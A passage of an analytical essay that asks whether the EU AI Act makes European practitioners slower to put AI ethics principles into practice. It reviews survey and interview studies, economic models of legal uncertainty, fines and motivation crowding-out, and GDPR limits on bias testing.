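But b would still combine the effect of the Act with those of the GDPR, language, schooling and anything else that differs between the continents and isn't in the equation. Some of these could be added as controls, but the Act couldn't, because every respondent in the EU lives under it. With answers from only one period, there is no way to compare a German who is subject to the Act with an otherwise identical German who isn't. A larger sample would make the estimate of b more precise, but it wouldn't separate the Act's effect from the others.

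Baldwin and colleagues say they used LASSO and mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that accounts for people being grouped into roles, to reduce confounding. These methods can identify which characteristics help predict familiarity but not which ones cause it, and some of the available controls would make the problem worse.

Any effect of the Act probably works partly through what people have heard about it, so comparing only people who know the Act equally well would remove that part of the effect.

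Such a control can remove much of an association, as the survey's own results show. In a model with experience as the only predictor, each step up the scale of AI development experience was associated with 0.182 points more familiarity with the principles. When Baldwin and colleagues added familiarity with governance initiatives and whether the person develops AI, the figure fell to 0.074 and was no longer statistically significant. This may be because experienced people come across governance initiatives at work and learn the principles from them. If so, experience does increase familiarity with the principles, and the fuller model leaves out nearly 60% of that effect.

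Controlling for familiarity with the Act could also create a false gap between European and non-European practitioners. An engineer in Hamburg may know the Act because the company's lawyers sent round slides about it. An engineer in Denver who knows it equally well has probably sought it out, and people who read about AI policy out of interest tend to know ethics principles too. Comparing the two would make Europeans look less knowledgeable about ethics principles, even if the Act had changed nothing.

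Company ethics policies pose a similar problem. Suppose the Act had two effects on European companies. It led them to write ethics guidelines, which taught their staff the principles, and it made their lawyers nervous, which discouraged ethics projects. An analysis that controlled for guidelines would leave out the first effect and keep the second, so the Act would look worse than it was.

It is safer to control for characteristics that the Act can't have changed, such as age, gender and field of study. Firm size is probably safe too, since few companies would have grown or shrunk in 2024 because of a law that didn't yet apply.

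### What the published responses could settle

A re-analysis of the published responses, which are on the research archive Zenodo as record 17905482, could test several of the rival explanations.

The analyst would first reweight the European sample to match the North American mix of firms, genders and roles. This means calculating the European average for each type of respondent, then weighting these averages by the North American shares. In the invented example, the European average would become 0.5 × 4.1 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 3.9, and the gap would disappear. If the real gap remained after this adjustment, the mix of respondents would not be the main explanation.

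The sample is too small to adjust for every characteristic at once. If the 118 Europeans resembled the whole sample, only about 16 would be women in mid-sized firms, and only some of those would have developed AI. An analyst would have to choose two or three characteristics, preferably before looking at the results, because trying many adjustments would probably turn up one that removes the gap and another that widens it.

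Repeating the comparison with only the Prolific respondents would show whether the gap depends on the people recruited through forums and the researchers' contacts. This should be easy if the data record how each person was recruited.

A comparison between British and EU respondents would be more interesting. The paper covers 43 countries, so the researchers must have had some record of where respondents were. If the Act is responsible for the gap, EU respondents should have lower ratings than British ones. But most EU respondents also answered in a second language, which could explain lower ratings too. Irish respondents could help separate the two explanations, since they speak English and live under the Act, but there are probably very few of them.

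This comparison would also be imprecise. Suppose the data contained 40 British respondents and 66 from the EU, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 0.3 points. The comparison could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or even 0.2 points, so finding no difference would not rule out an effect of the Act.

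The question about AI applications offers another test. The Act should influence people who work on human resources products, which include high-risk hiring tools, more than those who work on entertainment. A much wider European gap in human resources would be some evidence for the conjecture, and stronger evidence than the overall gap. The test would be rough because respondents could select many applications, and "human resources" covers both a program that ranks job applicants and one that answers questions about holiday leave.

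None of these analyses could show what Europeans knew before the Act, or separate the Act's influence from the GDPR's among people subject to both. The respondents also weren't a representative sample of practitioners in either region.

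## Why might a law slow down ethical work, or speed it up?

Economists and legal scholars have described several ways a law like the AI Act could hold ethical work back, and others it could help. These mechanisms would produce different kinds of caution, in different companies and at different times, so researchers can look for evidence of each separately.

### Waiting for the standards

A company that audits its hiring program today may find that next year's official standard requires a different audit. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue in a review for the Brookings Institution, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, that delay can be rational when a firm can't reverse an investment and doesn't know the future conditions. An audit is such an investment, because the company can't get its money back if it ran the wrong kind.

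Suppose a bias audit costs a company 100, and running it this year rather than next prevents harm worth 30. With probability p, a later standard will force the company to repeat the whole audit.

- Auditing now costs 100, plus another 100 with probability p, so 100 + 100p on average.
- Waiting costs 100 for next year's audit, plus 30 for the harm in the meantime, so 130.

Waiting is cheaper when 100 + 100p is more than 130, which means when p is above 0.3.

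This result depends heavily on the company having to redo the whole audit. If it could reuse half of the first audit, a repeat would cost 50, and waiting would be cheaper only if p exceeded 0.6. If it could reuse 70% or more, waiting would never be cheaper. Cleaned data and the code for comparing groups would probably still be usable if the standard changed, so the case for waiting is weaker than it first looks.

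The company can also have a reason to wait because most of the harm falls on applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. If the company bears only 5 of the 30, through complaints and lost customers, it saves money by waiting whenever p is above 0.05. With p at 0.2, for example, auditing now would cost the company 120 and waiting would cost it 105, but the total cost of waiting is 130 when the applicants' losses are included.

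The new high-risk deadline is 16 months after the old one. If the harm continues at 30 units a year, a team that waits until the new deadline instead of the old one allows another 40 units of harm. The delay therefore gives a team that cares about this harm more reason to audit now, but it lets a team that ignores the harm wait longer without losing anything.

Some companies consider postponing work that the law does not yet require. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. The head of compliance at Tiplu, which makes medical software, wondered which requirements the company had to meet already and which it should postpone to focus on innovation. But Empion, which works in human resources, had started early on risk analyses, validation and transparency, according to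 its head of research. It had as much reason to wait as any company, because its products are close to the uses that the high-risk duties will cover.

If teams are delaying ethical work because they are waiting for a standard, they should delay only the measures it will cover, and only until it comes out. Something else is holding them back if they also put off reducing their models' energy use, for which no such standard is due, or if they still haven't audited for bias a year after the standard covering it comes out.

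Hacker and colleagues also report that some firms are postponing full compliance until there are authorities to enforce the Act. Inspections might end this kind of delay, but a published standard wouldn't.

### Playing safe under vague rules

Vague rules can also push companies to do more than the law requires. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyzes when this happens. One of its examples is a railway whose sparks might set fire to nearby fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or by spending more on equipment that catches sparks. For an AI company, the equivalents are withholding a feature and taking more care over it.

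In their model, a company chooses a level of risk, x. It gains B(x) from taking that risk, and other people suffer expected harm L(x). The best level for society is x*, where a little more risk would add exactly as much harm as gain. The company doesn't know where a court will set the legal limit. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x, in which case the company has to pay for all the harm. Its expected profit is then:

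B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

At x*, a little more risk changes this profit by:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ and F′ are how much the harm and the probability of liability rise with each extra unit of risk. The first half of the formula is the temptation to take more risk because the company might avoid liability. The second half is the danger that more risk will make the company liable when it would otherwise have paid nothing.

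Suppose that at x*, the level of risk that is best for society, the company has a 50% chance of being liable, the harm is 100, and another unit of risk would add 10 to the harm. The company expects to avoid paying for half of that added harm, so it gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the extra risk. If the extra unit also raises the chance of liability by eight percentage points, the company expects to pay another 0.08 × 100 = 8. It would lose 3 overall, so it takes less risk than is best for society. If the chance of liability rises by only three points, the company gains 2 overall and takes too much risk.

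Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, which may be closer to the AI Act, whose fines punish breaches rather than compensate victims. With the same numbers and an eight-point rise, any fine above 10 / 0.08 = 125 leads to over-compliance. The Act's maximum fines are high enough to make over-compliance plausible for high-risk systems, but only if riskier systems are more likely to be fined. If nobody enforces the rules, the model predicts under-compliance.

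The effect may be small in either direction. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a rational firm might respond to greater uncertainty by putting slightly more or slightly less effort into compliance, even though the uncertainty costs it a lot. That cost is why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones. A company can therefore complain strongly that the AI Act is vague while doing about as much ethical work as before.

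Holding back a feature may be the more visible response to legal uncertainty. One of Hacker and colleagues' interviewees described customers who might want a machine to stop automatically in response to a worker's facial expression but were unsure whether the EU allowed it. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for safety, so such a customer might give up a protective feature that the Act permits, although the feature would probably count as high-risk.

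If vague rules are the cause of this caution, companies should release the features they have withheld, or reduce their extra testing, once official guidance clarifies the rules. If clear guidance changes nothing, expense or lack of demand is a better explanation.

### Paperwork instead of ethics

Legal paperwork can displace voluntary ethical work because people have limited time. If two engineers at the Lyon software house have 40 hours a month to test their hiring program on unusual CVs, and documenting the program for regulators takes 30 of those hours, they have only ten left for testing. The company would then complete the measures the Act requires and delay or skip the others.

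Hacker and colleagues' interviewees often complained about documentation. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with part of the German rules on bank risk management. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, would rather register a system than keep "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. A small legal technology company was budgeting for expert opinions and internal changes almost a year before the high-risk duties were due, so the burden can start early.

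These complaints are about cost. They don't show which work the companies dropped to make time, and it may not have been ethics work. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite studies in which complying with the GDPR diverted resources from product development. Documentation can also be useful ethics work. For example, an engineer who has to describe the training data may notice that it contains hardly any applicants over 50.

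If compliance work displaces voluntary ethical work, voluntary testing should fall as compliance work rises, especially in small companies that can't hire a compliance specialist. Records of how teams spend their time would test this directly. If voluntary testing holds steady and new features take longer instead, the law has slowed product development rather than ethical work.

### When a fine becomes a price

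A law might also weaken people's own reasons for acting ethically, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. An engineer who tests for bias because it seems right might stop once testing becomes the legal department's job.

The best-known evidence for crowding-out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine. The six centres removed the fine after week 16.

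| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine, and stayed high after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. In the first, parents had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The second doesn't involve morality. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were late, and some may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the fine, they could infer that a small charge was the worst they could expect.

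Neither explanation transfers easily to the AI Act. The parents faced a small fine they were sure to pay, whereas companies face a large one they may never receive. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The Act's fines also fall on the company rather than the engineer whose motivation is in question.

Later evidence on the original result is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment over 18 weeks and again found that lateness rose and stayed high. This time the study tracked individual families, and found that lateness increased most among those who were already late most often. If AI teams behaved the same way, a badly designed penalty would do the most damage among teams that were already careless.

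A French town got the opposite result. Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They attribute the fall to the town consulting parents about the scheme, explaining that lateness was unfair to staff, and charging more for longer delays and to richer families, with exclusion as a last resort. The scheme covered the whole town, so there was no comparison group without fines, and something else may have contributed to the fall.

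*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) tested the day-care situation in a survey experiment with people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for paid online tasks. Fines reduced the lateness that respondents anticipated, with very little sign of crowding-out. But people may not know how they would behave in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. Crowding-out has held up elsewhere, as in Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017), which researchers successfully replicated in 2024.

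If the AI Act crowds out engineers' own motivation, those who used to run ethics checks out of conviction will skip them unless a lawyer asks, and they will keep skipping them even after the legal pressure eases. If voluntary audits fell before August 2026 and recovered after the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, crowding-out would be a poor explanation for the fall.

### Promises that become commitments

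Companies may also worry that publishing an ethics principle will create a legal obligation. This fear has some basis in EU consumer law. Under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, if a company says it follows a code of conduct, breaking a commitment in that code can count as misleading consumers, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than an aspiration. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove a specific commitment such as "we test every release for gender bias" from the company's website but leave a general statement such as "we believe in fair AI".

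This means withholding a claim, though the testing may continue. The directive is nearly 20 years older than the Act, so the Act could at most have worsened an existing fear.

Customers can also turn general expectations into commitments. Tiplu told Hacker and colleagues about tenders that ask suppliers to confirm that a product meets, now and in future, "all legal requirements that may apply". A supplier that doesn't know what the rules will require might decide not to bid. These tenders are some evidence of pressure to make legal promises, but they don't show that companies publish fewer principles.

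Archived company websites could help show whether fear of legal commitments affects what companies say. If it does, specific claims should disappear from their sites while vague ones remain. If specific claims become more common instead, the fear isn't having much effect.

### Testing for bias without the data

The clearest legal conflict concerns testing for discrimination, and it comes from the GDPR rather than the AI Act. To find out whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company has to compare its decisions for applicants inside and outside that minority, so it needs to know or estimate who belongs to it. Deleting ethnicity from the data makes discrimination harder to detect and doesn't prevent it, because the program can still pick up on names, postcodes and schools.

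Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and job applicants may worry that refusing will count against them. Gender and age are not special categories, so the Lyon company's audit for bias against women would not face this obstacle, while an audit for bias against people of North African origin would.

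Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created a further exception, allowing providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it didn't cover deployers or the makers of other systems. It was also part of the high-risk rules, so nobody could rely on it in 2024 or 2025. In Hacker and colleagues' interviews, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the result a "compliance dilemma". Companies would have to show that their systems didn't discriminate, but didn't know whether they could lawfully use the data needed to check.

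The Omnibus moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which has applied since the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. As the European Union explains in the preamble, this lets providers test for bias while they prepare for the high-risk duties. If the exception had stayed in Article 10(5), they would have had to wait until December 2027.

Article 4a also extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They can use it only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article explicitly doesn't oblige them to test.

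Everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions, in addition to the rest of data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
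- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection regulators recommended that such testing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that limit.

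Some of these conditions could discourage thorough work. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties makes it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and the requirement to delete the data makes it harder to repeat the same test a year later. The exception also doesn't supply any data, so a company that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask, or find a lawful way to estimate it.

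If data protection law is holding European teams back, they should test for gender and age bias about as often as North American teams do, but less often for bias related to ethnicity or health. Tests involving ethnicity should also have become more common since July 2026. If European teams are reluctant to test for any kind of bias, that would need another explanation. The amended Act removes an obstacle to bias testing, so it doesn't explain the delay.

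### How legal duties can help

Legal duties can strengthen the position of people who already want to do ethical work. Suppose an audit costs a company 100 and saves it 60 in complaints. An ethics specialist who asks for the money will probably not get it. If skipping the audit also carries a 5% risk of a fine of 1,000, the audit saves another 50 on average, for a total of 110, which is more than it costs. The specialist can also take the request to the legal department, which may have the power to stop a release.

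The new roles and resources that Deng and colleagues found fit this explanation. Large companies also told Hacker and colleagues that they had begun building formal compliance systems across departments, overseen by managers. One small company described an extra round of compliance and legal review during development, "which simply takes time". The company is being more cautious in that it takes more care, which also delays the product. The explanation would fail if all the new money went to lawyers while ethics specialists had no more influence over releases than before.

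A law can also save time by giving everyone the same definitions. Engineers and managers who disagree about what counts as a sensitive use of AI can check Annex III. So far, the Act has done this only partly. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently, and that the Act's definition of a safety component doesn't match the one in vehicle law. The Omnibus has since rewritten the Act's definition of a safety component because the original was unclear. If shared definitions help, companies should spend less time deciding which rules apply to them.

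A law can also change what people think is normal. Colleagues who regarded an engineer's bias testing as a personal hobby may start to take it seriously. This is the opposite of crowding-out, and Deschamps and Pénin suggest that the French fines may have worked this way. They argue that people follow a norm partly because they believe others do, so punishing those who break it can protect it. By the same reasoning, an unenforced law could weaken the norm. Empion's head of research complained that companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on compliance while others ignore it.

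If the Act changes what people think is normal, it should also influence teams whose products it barely regulates. Teams working on music recommenders, for example, would probably start testing more for bias. If only the makers of high-risk systems change their behaviour, the threat of fines is a simpler explanation for the change.

### Compliance on paper

More ethics policies and officers don't necessarily mean more ethical products. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws were vague about what employers had to do, and many employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies and offices. Edelman argued that employers could use these to show respect for the law without changing how they treated people, a practice known as symbolic compliance. She also argued that judges came to accept the policies and offices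 as evidence of compliance.

An AI company could do something similar by appointing an ethics officer who has no say over releases, or by running an audit and filing the report unread. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) warn in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that companies can also satisfy the wording of the Act while defeating its purpose, although they found little documentation of this so far.

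Symbolic compliance is hard to distinguish from real care in a survey, because both kinds of company can truthfully report having guidelines, an ethics officer and regular audits. The difference is also hard to see from outside. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that the public will have access to little of the information companies record under the Act.

A better question is how often an audit leads a company to retrain a model, change a feature or postpone a release. If a company runs dozens of audits and none changes anything, symbolic compliance is a more likely explanation than excellent systems. If audits regularly lead to changes, the objection that compliance is symbolic doesn't apply to that company, even if it began auditing only because of the law.

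## Do other surveys and interviews show European practitioners holding back?

Other studies give little sign that Europeans implement ethics principles less than people elsewhere. Many people who work under the AI Act describe holding back, but mostly on products and innovation rather than on bias tests or other ethics measures. When ethical work is late, they often blame a lack of time, money or usable data.

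### Europe compared with other regions

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a regional comparison of practice. It surveyed senior executives in about 20 countries, at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on responsible AI, helped fund the work and employed four of the seven authors.

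Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers structures such as a governance process, a system for spotting risks and staff training. The operational score is the percentage of relevant safeguards, such as bias mitigation or tests against attacks, that the company has fully in place. This second score is much closer to what "implementing ethics principles" means.

North American and Asian companies scored highest on the organisational measure. Average operational scores were similar across regions, and Europe and North America had the smallest shares of companies with no safeguard fully in place. Large European companies may therefore have had fewer formal structures than North American ones, but their executives reported about as much ethical practice. Similarly, Baldwin and colleagues found that North American managers were the most likely to report an ethics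 committee.

The executives answered in February and March 2024, after the EU's institutions had agreed on the Act but before it entered into force. Their answers can't show what the Act did later, but they provide a baseline. If large European companies now lag in practice, most of that gap has probably opened since then.

The operational score would also miss some kinds of caution, because a safeguard that a company is still introducing counts as zero, the same as one it has never considered. A company introducing a safeguard slowly and thoroughly would score no better than one putting it off. Between 32% and 36% of the companies that answered were still introducing each of six data safeguards, such as checking that data represents the people a system will affect.

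The score also covers only the risks that executives said were relevant to them, so a company that sees no risk of discrimination doesn't score lower for not testing for bias. This probably didn't distort the comparison between Europe and North America much, because European executives named an average of 4.3 risks and North American executives named 4.2.

### Do companies that face regulation do less?

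Reuel and colleagues also asked whether companies were subject to AI-specific regulation or legal liability, or expected to be. Their published figures suggest that greater exposure went with higher scores of both kinds. The researchers seem to have read this result backwards, because they report that greater exposure went with lower scores. That would have fit the claim about European caution, since it would suggest that regulation might be getting in the way of ethical work.

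The question had five possible answers: already subject to such rules (22%), within three years (45%), within five years (9%), no (22%) and unsure (1%). For a regression, each answer needs a number. The regression for the organisational score was:

score = 74.9 − 2.13 × answer number

The minus sign means that higher-numbered answers went with lower scores. Whether this result counts for or against regulation depends on which answers had the high numbers.

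A regression line always passes through the averages of the data, so the average answer number can be calculated from the average organisational score. Another of the paper's regressions implies that this score was about 69.9, which gives an average answer number of (74.9 − 69.9) / 2.13, or about 2.3. The operational score gives the same result.

Numbering the answers in the order above, from 1 for "already" to 5 for "unsure", also gives an average of 2.3. Numbering them by increasing exposure, from 1 for "no" to 4 for "already", would give about 2.7. Higher numbers therefore probably meant less exposure, which would mean that the companies that expected no regulation had the lower scores.

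This isn't quite certain. The same share of companies (22%) answered "already" and "no", so swapping the numbers assigned to those answers would give the same average, though it would put the answers in a strange order.

On the more likely reading, companies already subject to AI rules scored about 6 points higher on organisation and about 7 points higher on safeguards than companies expecting none. That counts against the idea that regulation holds ethical work back. It doesn't show that regulation caused the difference, because companies in closely regulated industries may also have more money and more experience with audits. The question also covered AI rules anywhere in the world, not just the Act.

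Only 13.4% of the executives said that responsible AI slowed innovation or delayed products from reaching the market. This figure combines all regions, and it measures whether ethical work slows the business rather than how a law affects ethical work, which is what the claim is about.

### Awareness and attitudes

The higher awareness that Deng and colleagues found in studies of European practitioners also counts against the claim, but they define awareness as only recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation. They treat knowing how to do the work separately, and more than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners, even those responsible for it, often lacked the necessary expertise.

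The review isn't a strong regional comparison either. It gives two incompatible figures for the share of papers that included people from the US, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only 62 papers included people from the UK or the rest of Europe.

Some European studies describe what practitioners do. In one, German practitioners described formal requirements to make models explainable, which came from regulation, clients, risk management and company policy. If the law contributed to those requirements, it led these teams to take more care.

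Nearly all the studies in the review mention that companies give responsible AI too little support compared with product development. Practitioners say they have too little time to test systems properly and face resistance from managers when ethical work would delay a launch. These complaints recur from 2019 onwards and come from American companies as well as European ones. Ordinary deadline pressure is therefore a plausible reason for a European team to be late with a bias audit.

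A more recent survey, *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development* (Eryilmaz, 2026), analysed answers from 127 people in ten European countries and Türkiye, but it can't test the claim. A European association of IT societies distributed the questionnaire through its members in November 2024. Just over a third of respondents worked in technology, and more than half were aged 18 to 24.

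Respondents said how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "AI serves the interests of humanity and human welfare". These statements measure opinions about AI, not what people do at work. Eryilmaz found significant differences between countries, but countries averaged fewer than 12 respondents each, so a few unusual people could have a large effect on the results. The survey also had no North American group.

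The differences between countries don't match where the Act applies directly. People in England and Germany were the least likely to agree that AI balances transparency with privacy and security, while people in Italy and Türkiye agreed most. Of the four, only Germany and Italy are in the EU.

### Interviews before the first duties applied

The early interviews show what people expected from the Act. For *Voices from the Frontline*, Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese (2024) interviewed 21 companies while the Act was still a draft. The companies viewed it positively overall. They wanted more staff and information to help them comply, more detailed rules and more input from AI experts.

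A later paper by Lawo and colleagues adds that some of these companies found the legal terms unclear and the documentation burdensome, and needed help assessing bias. A lack of help could lead to delay, but companies that ask how to test for bias are at least considering doing it.

For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven people in Germany in July and August 2024, as the Act was entering into force. The group included a product manager, a lead AI engineer, and a project manager at an industry association. All were men, and most had management or advisory roles.

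The accounts of caution are mixed. Lawo and colleagues report a fear that vague risk categories would make some companies act with "excessive caution" and hinder AI innovation, while others would unknowingly break the rules. The project manager said that developers had become less innovative during the long negotiations over the Act, because companies were trying to prepare for several possible outcomes. He was talking about innovation in general and describing the industry from the outside.

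The paper also says that many companies may postpone innovation for fear of legal consequences, but two practitioners described indifference rather than caution. In the quotation that follows the paper's claim, a technology specialist at a large IT company predicted that, without any court judgments, many people would feel safe and carry on as they were. A product manager at a retail software company said that "nobody is talking about this AI Act", partly because it was not yet binding.

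The interviewees mostly described taking more care in their own work. The project manager reported that products already on the market had been sorted into risk categories before the Act entered into force. The lead engineer, at a small property company, stressed using balanced data and checking algorithms for bias. The retail software company was replacing detailed data about people with more general profiles.

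The head of digitalisation at another IT company thought that checking data quality and compliance might be making projects take longer for now, but that later projects would be faster. If a survey's only question were whether the Act had slowed projects down, this delay would count as a drawback of the law, though it may also reflect engineers carrying out an ethics measure.

The clearest reports that European practitioners may be holding back come from start-ups. Lawo and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Liebl and Klein in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to affect innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering stopping AI development or moving it out of the EU. The survey recorded intentions, and the proposal it covered changed before becoming law. A start-up that moves abroad may also continue its ethical work there.

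### Privacy measures that developers know but don't use

One interview study looked directly at whether European AI developers use one group of ethics measures, those that protect privacy. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers in 12 European countries between June and August 2024. They asked about 19 privacy measures and, in a follow-up survey, whether each developer had heard of, considered or used them.

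The developers knew most of the techniques, and many used simple ones such as removing personal details from data. They had rarely used advanced ones such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a system reveals little about any one person.

They gave mostly practical reasons. Advanced methods can be expensive and slow, and can make a model less useful. One developer thought that companies could deal with leaks of training data if they were "not in a hurry to push out models". Skipping an ethics measure in this way is a form of delay, but the cause is commercial pressure, and a law that slowed the launch might even help.

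Developers gave unclear regulation as one reason they felt unprepared for future privacy risks, and one said that "clear direction and clear advice" were missing. This fits the idea that teams wait for official guidance before choosing a method. But 14 of the 25 suggested regulation, standards or guidelines as a way to improve privacy, and many of them wanted clearer and stricter rules. One supported federated learning, which trains a model without collecting all the data in one place, as a way to comply with European law.

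Google partly funded the study and employed three of its six authors. Google has an interest in how Europe regulates AI, but a finding that developers want stricter rules doesn't clearly serve that interest.

The study has no American comparison group, but Klymenko and colleagues cite earlier research by Lee and colleagues, mainly on North American companies. Many practitioners in that research also felt badly equipped to protect privacy in AI products, so feeling unprepared is not specific to Europe.

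The developers interviewed in this study were familiar with many techniques they had hardly used. This also counts against the assumption that holding back from ethics principles makes people less familiar with them, which Baldwin and colleagues' explanation depends on.

### Interviews after the first duties began

By autumn 2025, when Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies and civil society groups, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models applied. They grouped what people told them under short headings, which mix several kinds of caution:

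| Reported effect | Kind of caution | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding AI or high-risk products | Withholding | Products |
| Arranging the business to minimise exposure to regulation | Withholding, if it means dropping a product or market | Products and markets |
| Longer development timelines | Care or delay, depending on what fills the extra time | Products |
| Learning and building internal capacity | Care | Staff and processes |
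| Vague compliance | Possibly delay | Legal duties |
| Calculated non-compliance | Not caution, though it may mean skipping a measure | Legal duties |

The strongest evidence of holding back here concerns whether companies build products at all. If a company decides not to build a hiring tool because hiring is a high-risk use, it does less ethical work because there is no tool to audit. Job applicants are exposed to an unaudited system only if a company sells the tool and skips the audit.

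A law can also fail to deter companies. In calculated non-compliance, a company weighs the risk of a penalty and decides to accept it, so more enforcement would probably make it do more ethical work.

The interviewees included companies that would benefit from simpler rules, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned it while the EU was preparing to amend the Act, so companies had a reason to emphasise their difficulties. But civil society groups also took part and defended the Act, and both sides broadly supported its aims.

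*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, gives more detail on why work is late. It draws on a survey of 15 professionals and interviews with ten experts, five of them academics. The survey, conducted mostly in German, closed on 11 March 2026, less than five months before the high-risk duties were then due to start, although the Commission had already proposed changes to the Act.

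Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least rather important for their organisation or projects. Only one organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Seven respondents spent less than ten hours a month working out which legal obligations applied and checking that their projects met them.

This is the best evidence of delay in these interviews and surveys, but respondents did not attribute it to fear of the law. One said the main challenge was finding the capacity to meet the Act's obligations alongside daily delivery deadlines. Industry interviewees told Lai and colleagues that their companies often handled the Act on a best-effort basis. Respondents were also unsure how to apply the Act's provisions to particular projects, which could make them wait.

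Getting suitable data is a further obstacle to testing. Nine of the 15 named cost and effort as a barrier, and seven named gaps in the data's coverage of different groups of people. Some organisations had plenty of data from real customers, but contracts, consent and data protection made it hard to reuse for testing. If these problems hold up a bias test, European law has contributed to the delay, but mainly through the GDPR.

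The five respondents who worked on high-risk systems appeared less prepared than the other ten, with a readiness index of 40 out of 100 compared with 60. They also rated the Act as more important. Their readiness score may have been lower because they had more to do or knew more about what was missing. With only five people, the difference could also be due to chance.

The low number of hours doesn't mean that these teams neglected ethics, because Lai and colleagues measured compliance work. An engineer might spend days testing a model for errors and only an hour relating the results to the Act. Either ethical testing or compliance work can grow while the other stays the same.

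### Surveys by firms that sell advice

Business surveys often produce the most striking figures, but their publishers may have something to gain. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 500 managers in Germany in 2024. More than half expected regulation to restrict their opportunities for AI innovation, and fewer than a fifth expected the Act to improve them. Almost half of the companies had not yet prepared intensively for the Act.

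Deloitte sells legal advice about the Act, so it benefits if companies worry about being unprepared, though that doesn't make the answers false. The managers predicted an effect on innovation, which might lead them to withhold products, but they didn't report that anyone had skipped an ethics measure. Many had not prepared intensively in 2024, which is unsurprising because the high-risk duties were still about two years away.

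Arthur Cox, the law firm that published *Navigating the EU AI Act*, also advises companies on compliance. A quarter of the respondents to its survey were unsure whether the Act would treat them as a provider or a deployer. Some of this confusion is understandable, because 40% were developing AI tools with other companies, which makes it harder to tell who counts as the provider.

This confusion could affect companies' caution in different ways. Suppose a bank and a software company build a credit-scoring program together. If each believes the other is the provider, neither may test it for bias. If each believes that it is the provider itself, both may test it. They might also abandon the project because neither wants the provider's duties. The survey result shows that companies are uncertain, but not how they respond.

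### What people can't know about a law's effect

Interviews are a good way to learn how a law might affect practitioners' work. An engineer can explain that a lawyer stopped a launch, or that a team couldn't get permission to test a system on customer data. Release dates alone wouldn't show these reasons.

It is much harder for an engineer to know what would have happened without the law. Imagine 100 European teams that each planned a bias audit this year. Thirty postpone it and say they are waiting for clearer rules under the Act. But 25 of them were short of staff and would have postponed anyway, so the Act delayed only five audits. It also persuaded ten other companies that had never planned an audit to run one. Overall, the Act increased the number of audits by five, even though 30 teams truthfully said they were waiting for clearer rules.

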